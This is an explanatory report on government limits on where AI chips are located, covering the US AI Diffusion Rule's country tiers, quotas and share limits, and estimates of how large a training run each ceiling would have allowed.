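# Limits on where AI computing power is located, and who can build frontier AI

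## What does it mean to limit where AI chips are located?

Limits on the location of AI computing power are government rules that cap how many AI chips a company or country may have outside a favoured group of states. AI chips are processors specialised for the arithmetic behind AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, and they cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an explainer by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development through data. American companies design nearly all of the leading chips, so the United States can attach conditions to their export almost anywhere. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included explicit limits on location, but the United States never enforced the rule, so much of the evidence on what such limits do is indirect.

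The case for limits starts with the enormous amount of computing power, or "compute", needed to train the most capable models. A government that can decide where compute goes may also be able to decide who trains those models.

### Training a model and serving it

A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, chips run batches of data through the model, measure how far off its predictions were, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for many batches, and the whole process is called a training run. Afterwards, the developer can serve the model to users. Chips then apply the finished parameters to each new request, which is called inference.

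The chips in a training run have to keep combining their results because each adjustment to the model builds on the ones before it. Developers have therefore mostly used clusters, which are groups of chips networked closely enough to work on one run. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of strategic competition between states over AI, describes training as long, intensive computation with fairly predictable power use, typically in dedicated facilities. Inference, which means running a trained model, consists of a huge number of small, separate jobs that a company can do wherever it has chips.

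Training and inference use much the same hardware, though. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and training, and inference for around a billion users. So a government that caps the number of chips in a country to limit training there will also keep out chips that would have been used only to answer people's questions.

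### Measuring compute

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in it. The largest run for which Epoch AI lists an estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate for Grok 4 is about 50 times that threshold.

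Why does this take so many chips? Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real runs lose a good part of that while chips wait for data, so suppose the developer gets 40% of it. A single H100 would then need about 40,000 years to do the arithmetic for Grok 4. To finish in 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), the developer needs:

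5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 H100s

A frontier training run is one as large as those behind the most capable models of its time, and the computing power it requires has also been rising. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and extrapolating the trend from there would make the largest runs of late 2026 close to ten times as large as its training run. A cluster big enough for a frontier run in one year may therefore be far too small two years later.

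Companies use many different chips, so researchers convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By this measure, OpenAI's compute grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025.

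US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It does twice as many 8-bit operations per second, which gives the same TPP.

All of these units measure only arithmetic. That matters more than it used to, because other parts of the chip have improved at different speeds. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) find in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 16-bit computing speed doubled every 1.43 years in Nvidia's best data-centre chips, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Inference depends heavily on memory, and inference capacity can grow at a very different rate from compute.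 Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while compute grew only 2.6 times. A ceiling in TPP is therefore a rather poor guide to how many users a country could serve. It is a better guide to training, though it still leaves out how well the chips are networked.

### Four facts about a chip

The country where a chip is located is separate from who owns it, who operates it and who uses it. People tend to conflate these when they talk about "a country's compute."

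A hypothetical data centre in Malaysia has 100,000 H100s. A Japanese investment firm owns the chips. An American cloud company operates the data centre and decides which customers get an account. A French start-up rents the whole cluster for four months and trains a model on it remotely from Paris. Is this Malaysian, Japanese, American or French compute?

Several governments can have power over the same AI cluster, each in a different way. Suppose a cluster in Malaysia has a Japanese owner, an American operator and a French developer using it. Malaysia can inspect the building or cut off its electricity, Japan can regulate the owner, and France can regulate the developer and its model. The United States can give orders to the operator, and would also have some control through the export licence for the chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside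 the United States, treats a government's authority over operators as a jurisdictional "hook" through which operators could keep records for their home government, check what AI companies say about their use of compute, and enforce rules abroad.

The practical value of such ties is less clear. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compare the AI supply chain positions linked to a country's firms with those located in its territory. Swiss-based companies have links to nine positions, while Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnam-based companies have links to one, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of connection is enough to establish government control.

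The invented case is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, so two of the leading developers train largely on chips that other companies own. Renting across borders is common enough to worry the US government. seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Financial Times, describes Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia as favoured routes for Chinese AI developers. Under US rules of November 2026, cloud providers have 90 days to obtain licences and show that they have no restricted end users. These rules restrict who can use a chip, which is different from limiting where it is located.

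### Three kinds of limit

Governments can write a limit on location in three ways. The numbers in these examples are invented.

- A share limit is a ceiling on the percentage of a company's compute that may be in a given place. Example: a cloud company may keep at most 10% of its compute in any one country outside the favoured group.
- A country quota is a ceiling on the total compute that exporters may ship to one country. Example: Brazil may receive 200,000 H100-equivalents over three years, whoever buys them.
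- A site threshold is an amount of compute at one facility, or at linked facilities, above which a licence is needed. Example: a company needs a licence to put more than 50,000 H100-equivalents on one campus.

These limits behave differently as the industry grows. Under the 10% share limit, a company with a million H100-equivalents may put 100,000 of them in Malaysia. That is too few to repeat the Grok 4 run in 100 days, but if the company triples in size, its allowance triples to 300,000, which is more than enough. A country quota stays fixed until officials revise it, and all buyers in the country share it. With training runs growing fivefold a year, a quota that would have covered one frontier run will cover a fifth of one a year later. A site threshold does not restrict the total, because a company can stay below it by building more and smaller sites, provided the authorities do not treat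 them as linked.

None of the three depends on who uses the chips. Under any of them, the French start-up in the example could lose its cluster in Malaysia and still rent an equivalent one in Texas.

### How compute is spread across countries

Public estimates of who has the compute differ partly because they measure different facts about the chips. The most recent estimate, published in October 2026 and summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, used customs records to work out where chips ended up. This was possible because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explains in the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) built a database of individual clusters and added up their performance by country. The AI Chip Owners explorer groups chips by the company that owns them, wherever they are located.

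| Estimate | Date | United States | China | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips ended up, from customs records (Epoch AI) | since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | about 10%, including chips China makes itself | Smuggling and inconsistent trade records |
| Where known clusters stand (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Most clusters are missing |
| Who owns the chips (Epoch AI and Epoch AI) | end of 2025 | 71%, for the five largest owners alone | just over 5% | Some chips and owners are missing |

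The drop from 15% to 10% does not necessarily show a Chinese decline, because the estimates use different methods. Epoch AI cautions that the cluster database covers only 10–20% of global performance (cited by Tech Jack Solutions). Federal Reserve staff who worked with Epoch AI's data treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because information on Chinese systems is so limited (Federal Reserve, 2026). The customs-based estimate is probably the best of the three for location. It also lets us compare the number of chips with their computing power. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power. If so, the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

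Smuggling is the largest known gap in the customs data. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. Regulators are not much better able than researchers to track these chips, and Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, describes growing interest among US policymakers in ways to check a chip's physical location.

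Satellite images offer a partial check. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* was using them, along with building permits, to track 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. In its data, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

All of these numbers also come from one organisation, so an error in its assumptions about chip sales could affect several of them at once. They also go out of date quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by You, calculates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, some 60% of all the compute ever sold is less than a year old, and a country's share can change quickly. Shares are currently shifting towards the United States, which took 78% of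 new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何.

### From chips to developers

The customs figures leave about 18% of the world's AI compute for all countries other than the United States and China combined. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's total, and that total is 10% of the world's compute, then China has about 2 million and the other countries together have around 3.6 million, enough for some 25 runs of Grok 4's size at once. This calculation mixes estimates with different dates and could easily be off by a factor of two. Still, the other countries seem to have enough chips in total, but the chips are scattered over many countries and owners, many are busy with inference, and American companies operate a good part of them.

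Limits on where AI chips are located affect how the chips are distributed, and can stop a large cluster from forming in a particular place. If a limit keeps large clusters out of a country, does it also keep that country's developers from building frontier AI?

A limit on the chips in a country would limit what its developers could train if they had to train at home and on one site. But a Brazilian company that cannot get 145,000 H100s in Brazil might rent them in the United States, if an American provider accepts it as a customer and the US government allows the sale. It might also try to train across several smaller sites, or settle for a smaller run and use the compute more efficiently. Gomes points to DeepSeek R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 under severe export restrictions and presented as a rival to the leading American models, and concludes that controls on access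 are not enough to prevent highly capable models. That is a fair conclusion, but R1 is evidence only about how close a developer can get to the leaders with less compute. It is harder to say whether a developer in the same position could carry out a training run as large as the leaders', which depends first on how high a government sets the limits.

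## How would the AI Diffusion Rule have limited compute abroad?

The AI Diffusion Rule combined share limits with country quotas and added a separate ceiling for each approved company in each country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, set out the rule in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS published it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply.

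The rule would have required a US licence to ship an advanced AI chip to any country, unless an exception applied. A chip counted as advanced if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, which is about 30% of an H100's, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a high enough density of computing power. The requirement also covered chips that foreign factories make with American technology or software, so it would have applied to the leading chips, which are made in Taiwan. Earlier US controls had required licences mainly for China, other countries under US arms embargoes, and some others that BIS considered risky. The new rule would have extended the requirement to countries such as Brazil and Poland.

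### Three groups of countries

How hard it would have been to get chips depended on the country:

- The listed allies were twelve European countries (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom), along with Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Together with the United States, people often call them Tier 1. Companies based there could buy as many chips as they liked without a licence, once they had certified that they would follow certain conditions.
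- The embargoed countries were China, including Macau, and the other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS would normally refuse a licence, as it already did.
- The middle group, or Tier 2, was every other country. Buyers there faced the ceilings described below.

BIS chose the listed allies because their governments had measures against diversion, the transfer of legally exported chips to forbidden users, and because their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its partners. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members made the list. Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were in the middle group. The rule had no procedure for countries to request a move up.

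The limits would have depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where the chips were located. A Brazilian company with a data centre in France could not have used the exception for France, because the exception excluded any buyer whose ultimate parent company was based outside the United States and the listed allies.

### Share limits on companies with universal approval

Applying for a licence for every shipment would have been slow, so BIS offered companies a way round it. A validated end user is a company that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips under set conditions. Companies based in the United States or a listed ally could apply for "universal" approval, which covered data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries. In return, an American company had to keep:

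- at least 50% of its compute in the United States
- at least 75% of its compute in the United States and the listed allies together
- no more than 7% of its compute in any one middle-group country.

A company based in a listed ally would have faced the 75% and 7% limits but not the 50% one. A Japanese cloud company, for example, could have kept all its chips in Japan.

The percentages applied to the total TPP of all the advanced chips a company owned, including those in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted the chips of the company, its subsidiaries and its parent companies together, so an American firm could not have gained a separate 7% allowance by setting up a Malaysian subsidiary. Because chips were counted by owner, those that OpenAI or Anthropic rented from a cloud company would have used up the cloud company's allowance. BIS's official FAQ, *Public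 Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, confirms that the chips' owner had to apply for approval. If a different company operated the chips, it needed approval too.

Approved companies would have had to report their chips to BIS, facility by facility, on 1 February and 1 August each year, including chips shipped but not yet installed. BIS would have used those two dates to check the 50% limit. The text gives no date for measuring the other two limits, which forbid a company to "transfer or install" more than 25% of its compute outside the United States and the listed allies, or more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

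Suppose an American company owns 1 million H100-equivalents. It would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in the middle group as a whole, and up to 70,000 in any one of those countries. To use the full 250,000, it would have to build in at least four of them, because three could hold only 210,000.

Now suppose that the same company wants to put 300,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia. It needs a total of

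300,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 4.3 million

so it would have to more than quadruple in size first. Once a company is at the limit, every 1,000 chips it adds in Malaysia require it to add about 13,300 somewhere else.

| Company's total (H100-equivalents) | Minimum in the United States | Maximum in the middle group | Maximum in one middle-group country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 7,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 70,000 |
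| 4,300,000 | 2,150,000 | 1,075,000 | 301,000 |

The share limits would therefore have restricted small owners first. A data centre has to be a certain size to be useful for a given job, whoever builds it. To put a cluster of 50,000 H100-equivalents in one middle-group country, a company would have needed at least 714,000 in total. A smaller cloud company with 100,000 could have put only 7,000 there. In a fact sheet released with the rule, the White House described the 7% allowance as "likely amounting to hundreds of thousands of chips". Only a company with around 3 million H100-equivalents or more would have had an allowance that large for a single country. On the rough totals in the previous section, the five largest owners averaged about that many at the end of 2025, nearly a year after the rule came out.

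A small American company could instead have applied for national approval in the country where it wanted to build. The ceilings under that approval did not depend on a company's size.

### Quotas and ceilings in the middle group

A middle-group buyer without special approval could still have applied for an ordinary licence. BIS would normally have approved these applications until the chips licensed to the buyer's country reached its quota for 2025 to 2027, which was 790 million TPP, or 50,000 H100s. After that it would have refused them. Chips delivered before 2025 would not have counted towards the quota, and neither would chips that later broke or left the country. A government could have had its quota raised by up to 100%, to about 100,000 H100s, by giving the United States assurances about how it would protect the chips.

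Every country would have had the same quota. India, with about 1.4 billion people, could have received no more chips through ordinary licences than Malta, with roughly half a million.

National approval was the more generous route. A company from any country without an embargo could apply to become a validated end user in one named country, and its ceiling there would have risen every quarter until the start of 2027:

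| Quarter | Ceiling per company per country (TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 633 million | 40,000 |
| 2025, second | 950 million | 60,000 |
| 2025, third | 1,266 million | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth | 1,583 million | 100,000 |
| 2026, first | 1,899 million | 120,000 |
| 2026, second | 2,690 million | 170,000 |
| 2026, third | 3,482 million | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
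| 2027, all four | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

These are totals, not additions. A company with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could have added 20,000 in the next quarter.

BIS based the ceilings on its forecast of the clusters the most advanced models would need. It aimed to keep each approved company about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the frontier. The next section covers how large a training run the ceilings would actually have allowed.

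National approval required a company to meet US federal security standards, remove Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment from its supply chain, and give BIS a list of its customers twice a year. The company also had to show it could verify that the chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals between the data centre and secure servers nearby. One part of the rule makes an agreement between the host government and the United States a condition of approval, but another says only that the US government "may" ask for assurances first.

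A buyer in the middle group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using any of its country's quota. The buyer had to get the chips directly, not through a distributor, and BIS counted all companies with the same ultimate parent as one buyer. The White House said that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were this small. That may well be true of the number of orders, but a single order for 100,000 H100s contains as much compute as about 59 orders of the maximum exempt size.

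### Why a country could exceed its quota

Chips that went to validated end users did not count towards a country's quota, whether the users' approval was universal or national. BIS also put no limit on how many of these companies could operate in one country, so the quota did not cap a country's total compute.

In 2027, a hypothetical middle-group country whose government has an agreement with the United States could import 100,000 H100-equivalents under ordinary licences, its doubled quota. Two local companies with national approval could have another 320,000 each. Three American cloud companies, each with 3 million H100-equivalents worldwide, could add 210,000 each. The total would be 1.37 million, more than 13 times the doubled quota.

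The rule would mainly have limited how much compute any one owner could have in a middle-group country. The country as a whole could still have had a large supply, provided that it was split among several owners and that BIS had approved most of them. This split would matter little for serving models to users, but it might matter a lot for a frontier training run, because one developer would need to assemble enough chips from owners whose holdings were each limited.

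### The separate ban on frontier training

Besides the ceilings, BIS required validated end users to agree not to train certain models, in whole or in part, outside the United States and the listed allies without permission. They also could not train them for a customer based outside those countries, wherever the chips were.

The ban covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters to themselves, if training took more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not cover models less capable than the best openly published one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. Companies could fine-tune a covered model abroad (train it further for a particular purpose) using up to 25% of the compute originally used to train it. They could also use their chips abroad to run any model for customers.

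This would have closed off much of the remote route raised in the previous section. An American provider with universal approval could not have trained a covered model for a Brazilian developer without permission from BIS, even on chips in Texas. Buyers in the listed allied countries who used the licence exception would have had to make a similar promise about renting out their chips. For validated end users, both the location of the chips and the developer's nationality would have been barriers to frontier training.

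One reason to have ceilings as well as a ban is that it is much easier to count chips than to find out what they are computing. A ban also depends on the owner staying in control of the chips. BIS evidently worried about this, since it required approved companies to have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing them. If a government did take over a data centre, a ceiling would at least have limited how much compute it got.

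### The government's reasons

BIS gave two main security reasons for the rule. First, Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy chips they could not import directly. Second, very capable AI models might help people develop biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or conduct mass surveillance, so BIS wanted the clusters that train such models to be in countries with a low risk of misuse. Spreading the technology gradually would also give governments time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters appeared elsewhere.

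These two reasons support different parts of the rule. Security checks and reports on where chips are can reduce diversion, and would be useful even if companies could build as much as they liked. A share limit does little about smuggling, because 70,000 chips in a badly guarded data centre are easier to steal than 300,000 in a well-guarded one. Share limits make more sense as a way to decide where frontier training happens, and the White House fact sheet listed "keeping frontier training at home" among their benefits.

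BIS also had economic reasons not to limit compute abroad too tightly. It wanted foreign companies to be able to use American AI, and it expected American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead. A total ban on large clusters in the middle group would have prevented that. Share limits allowed American companies to grow overseas as long as they grew at home too.

*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a real risk that cloud companies would move compute abroad without the limits. It says they naturally go where power is cheap, building is easy and governments offer subsidies, and that some of those places are neither reliably aligned with the United States nor well insulated from China. The government never enforced the limits, yet compute did not leave the country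 on a large scale. The United States still took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the customs-based estimates in the previous section. However, the 7% limit would have applied to each country separately, and a high US share is compatible with very fast growth in a few places such as Malaysia.

The rule also had a diplomatic purpose. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, points out that BIS gained leverage by restricting chips everywhere and then offering exemptions. Data centre companies that wanted an exemption would have to track their chips and report on them. Rhodium Group also infers that the United States wanted to make other countries dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could produce enough chips to offer an alternative. BIS did not state this aim so bluntly, but it hoped the low default quotas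 would encourage companies to seek approval.

### The case for the rule

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, was among the rule's most prominent defenders. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) describes three goals that seem to conflict: keeping the United States and its partners in the lead, managing security risks, and spreading the benefits of AI. The rule was meant to achieve all three by controlling one input, compute. Because chips are physical and the United States can decide who buys them, compute gives it leverage over AI development that it does not have over ideas or data. Heim also expected the rule to put compute providers from the United States and the listed allies in a strong position.

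This argument depends on compute still mattering even when other countries' models are nearly as good. In another 2025 commentary, which Longterm Wiki reproduces in part, Heim predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year. He argued that people would draw the wrong conclusion from this, because the United States would still own far more chips, and a country needs chips to use AI throughout its economy as well as to train it.

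If Heim is right about that, the amount of compute that American companies own is a large part of the advantage. An American company that builds in Malaysia still owns its chips, so the argument supports approving American companies ahead of others more than it supports making them keep half of their compute at home. To defend the 50% limit, one also has to believe that a host government could take control of the chips or interfere with them, or that the United States benefits from having the data centres on its own soil.

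### Objections and replies

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) called the caps on compute exports to most countries "unprecedented". The caps could have hurt chipmakers, cloud companies and foreign governments.

Chipmakers risked losing sales under the rule. It capped chip purchases by buyers in most countries, and a customer who reached the cap might have turned to a Chinese supplier such as Huawei. The original chipmaker might also have lost later sales, since customers who have written their software for one company's chips are slow to switch.

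Defenders of the rule could reply that the largest markets had no ceiling, and that a ceiling abroad reduces sales only when nobody else wants the chips. When demand exceeds supply, chips that cannot be sold in Malaysia can be sold in Texas instead. China also had few chips to spare, and a large share of those were smuggled American ones. This reply is fairly convincing for the first few years, but it becomes weaker as Chinese production grows. The ceilings would also have given Chinese companies customers with a reason to try their products.

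Cloud companies instead complained that the limits would interfere with decisions about where to build. A company that had found cheap power and a willing government in one country might have had to stop at the 7% limit and find another country for the rest. A company with universal approval would also have had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data centre and 60 days before moving chips between countries, and have an outside assessor check its security every year.

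Universal approval would have replaced many separate licences with one, and BIS intended to rule on a complete application within 30 days. This would have been an improvement for shipments to countries where companies already needed licences, such as the Gulf states, but a new burden for shipments to countries where they did not, such as Brazil. The effect would also have depended on the company's size, because a firm with millions of chips can afford a compliance department and has a large allowance in each country, while a small cloud company has neither.

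Governments in the middle group objected to their place in the ranking and to depending on American permission. The rule split the European Union, a single market, into two groups. A country that did everything BIS asked could double its quota but would stay in the middle group.

BIS could reply that the rule left these countries free to use American models over the internet, build data centres through approved companies, and train any model short of the frontier. That is a lot of access, but it does not answer the complaint about who decides. Harithas called it "naive" to assume that middle-group countries would meekly accept dependency. He expected them to try to join the top group first, and thought those that failed might move closer to China or form their own bloc. A bloc would have been a problem for the United States, because the quotas worked partly by making each country negotiate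 alone.

The government never enforced the rule, so nobody knows which of these things would have happened. The objection about Chinese competition could have taken years to test. The diplomatic harm is easier to assess because it came immediately. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies in the months after the rule came out.

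### The decision not to enforce it

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The cloud companies and the middle-group governments had made these complaints in almost the same terms. The announcement included no estimate of either harm.

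The new administration still wanted to keep advanced chips away from China. On the same day, BIS warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. But the administration gave up trying to ration compute among countries that were neither close allies nor adversaries.

BIS did all this in a press release, and promised to publish one regulation later to repeal the rule and another to replace it. Meanwhile, the rule's text was still part of the export regulations. Morrison Foerster describes continuing uncertainty over which parts still applied, until BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026. The announcement's legal status was also unclear enough that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, issued a decision a year later. That decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce,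 Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), concerns whether the rescission came under the Congressional Review Act, a law that lets Congress overturn agencies' rules.

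## How large a training run would fit under the limits?

The highest ceiling in the AI Diffusion Rule, 320,000 H100s for one approved company in one country, would have allowed a training run about twice as large as Grok 4's. The default quota for a whole country, 50,000 H100s, would have allowed a run about a third as large as Grok 4's. Both estimates assume that one developer gets every chip allowed and uses them only for training for 90 days. Large developers use most of their chips for other things, so the practical limits would have been tighter.

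### From chips to operations

The size of a run depends on four numbers:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves. With an H100's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, 40% utilisation and 90 days (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds), one chip does:

9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

| Ceiling in the rule | H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Share of Grok 4's run |
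|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly purchases without a licence, per buyer | 1,700 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1% |
| Country quota, 2025–27 | 50,000 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 31% |
| 7% limit, for an owner of 1 million | 70,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 43% |
| Doubled country quota | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 62% |
| 7% limit, for an owner of 3 million | 210,000 | 6.5 × 10²⁶ | 129% |
| National approval, end of 2026 | 270,000 | 8.3 × 10²⁶ | 166% |
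| National approval, 2027 | 320,000 | 9.8 × 10²⁶ | 197% |

About 32,500 H100s would be enough to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the rule's separate ban on frontier training. Every ceiling in the table except the first is higher than that, so in those cases the chip limits alone would not have kept training runs below the threshold.

Newer chips do not change these results much, because the rule set quotas by computing power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the combined speed of 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs at 2 × 10²² operations per second, which makes each one about 2.7 times as fast as an H100. Roughly 18,000 of them would have filled a country's quota.

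### How much the assumptions matter

A utilisation of 40% is somewhat generous. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. That figure is for the H800, a chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. Epoch AI assumes 30% for its hypothetical 100-day run on GB200s.

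| Assumptions | 50,000 H100s | 320,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 15% utilisation, 90 days, 16-bit | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 30%, 100 days, 16-bit | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 8.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 40%, 90 days, 16-bit | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 9.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 40%, 90 days, 8-bit | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 40%, 270 days, 16-bit | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 40%, 270 days, 8-bit | 9.2 × 10²⁶ | 5.9 × 10²⁷ |

Lower precision is the easiest way to get more training out of a quota. An H100's TPP is the same at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so a developer that switches to 8-bit can double the computation in its run without using more of its quota. The gain may be smaller in practice. For MiniMax-M2, a Chinese model trained in 8-bit, Denain and Wu use a peak speed only about 1.5 times the 16-bit speed.

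A developer can also train for longer. Nine months of training on 50,000 H100s would use nearly as much computing power as Grok 4's training did. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop being worthwhile, since a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms.

Training for longer helps less than the table suggests, because other developers' training runs keep growing in the meantime. Suppose frontier runs grow fivefold a year. If a developer with a fixed number of chips trains for T years, the size of its run is proportional to T, but the frontier grows by a factor of 5ᵀ by the time it finishes. The ratio T ÷ 5ᵀ is highest at T = 1 ÷ ln 5, or about seven and a half months. Even at that length, the run is only about 38% larger relative to the frontier than a 90-day run.

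### The largest training runs

According to Epoch AI, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. So a single developer with the entire default country quota could have exceeded every known training run of 2024. Epoch AI expects about 30 models to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

Estimates for 2025 models vary a lot in quality. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February, at 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Claude Opus 4, from May, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, but labels the second estimate speculative. It puts Grok 4, from July, at 5 × 10²⁶, and warns of significant uncertainty because the estimate relies largely on public statements by xAI that are often vague. The Grok 4 estimate is at least physically plausible, since the single cluster of 200,000 H100s described in xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* could do that much computation in about 73 days at 40% utilisation.

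Less evidence is available for 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 GPUs from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell NVL72 systems, according to the Chinese gaming site 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026). If these were GB200s, the cluster was equivalent to about 270,000 H100s. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could do about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit or 1.7 × 10²⁷ in 8-bit. The run's actual length and utilisation are unknown, so these figures are only a rough guide to its size.

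That is well below the trend's projected value for December 2026, about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 1.6 million H100s running for 90 days at 16-bit precision. Growth may have slowed, Grok 4 may have been ahead of the trend, or someone may have done a larger run that outsiders cannot estimate. The next jump could still be large, because 3DM also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested 400,000 GPUs for the next generation.

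The GPT-6 cluster is about as large as the 270,000 H100s that BIS would have allowed an approved company in one middle-group country in the last quarter of 2026. BIS wanted these companies to be about a year behind. If the report about GPT-6 is right, an approved company could have had a cluster that size within weeks of Brockman's interview, though OpenAI must have had its own for some months by then.

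### The largest data centres

Data centres are easier to measure than training runs because they are visible in satellite images. The table compares the largest known site at several dates with two of the rule's ceilings. The estimates up to May 2026 and the projection for 2027 come from Epoch AI, and the figure for November 2026 comes from its *Trends in AI* (2026).

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | National approval ceiling then, as share of site | Country quota, as share of site |
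|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 200,000 | 20% | 25% |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 470,000 | 21% | 11% |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 | 22% | 7% |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,500,000 | 18% | 3% |
| November 2027, projected | Cedar Rapids (QTS) | 3,500,000 | 9% | 1% |

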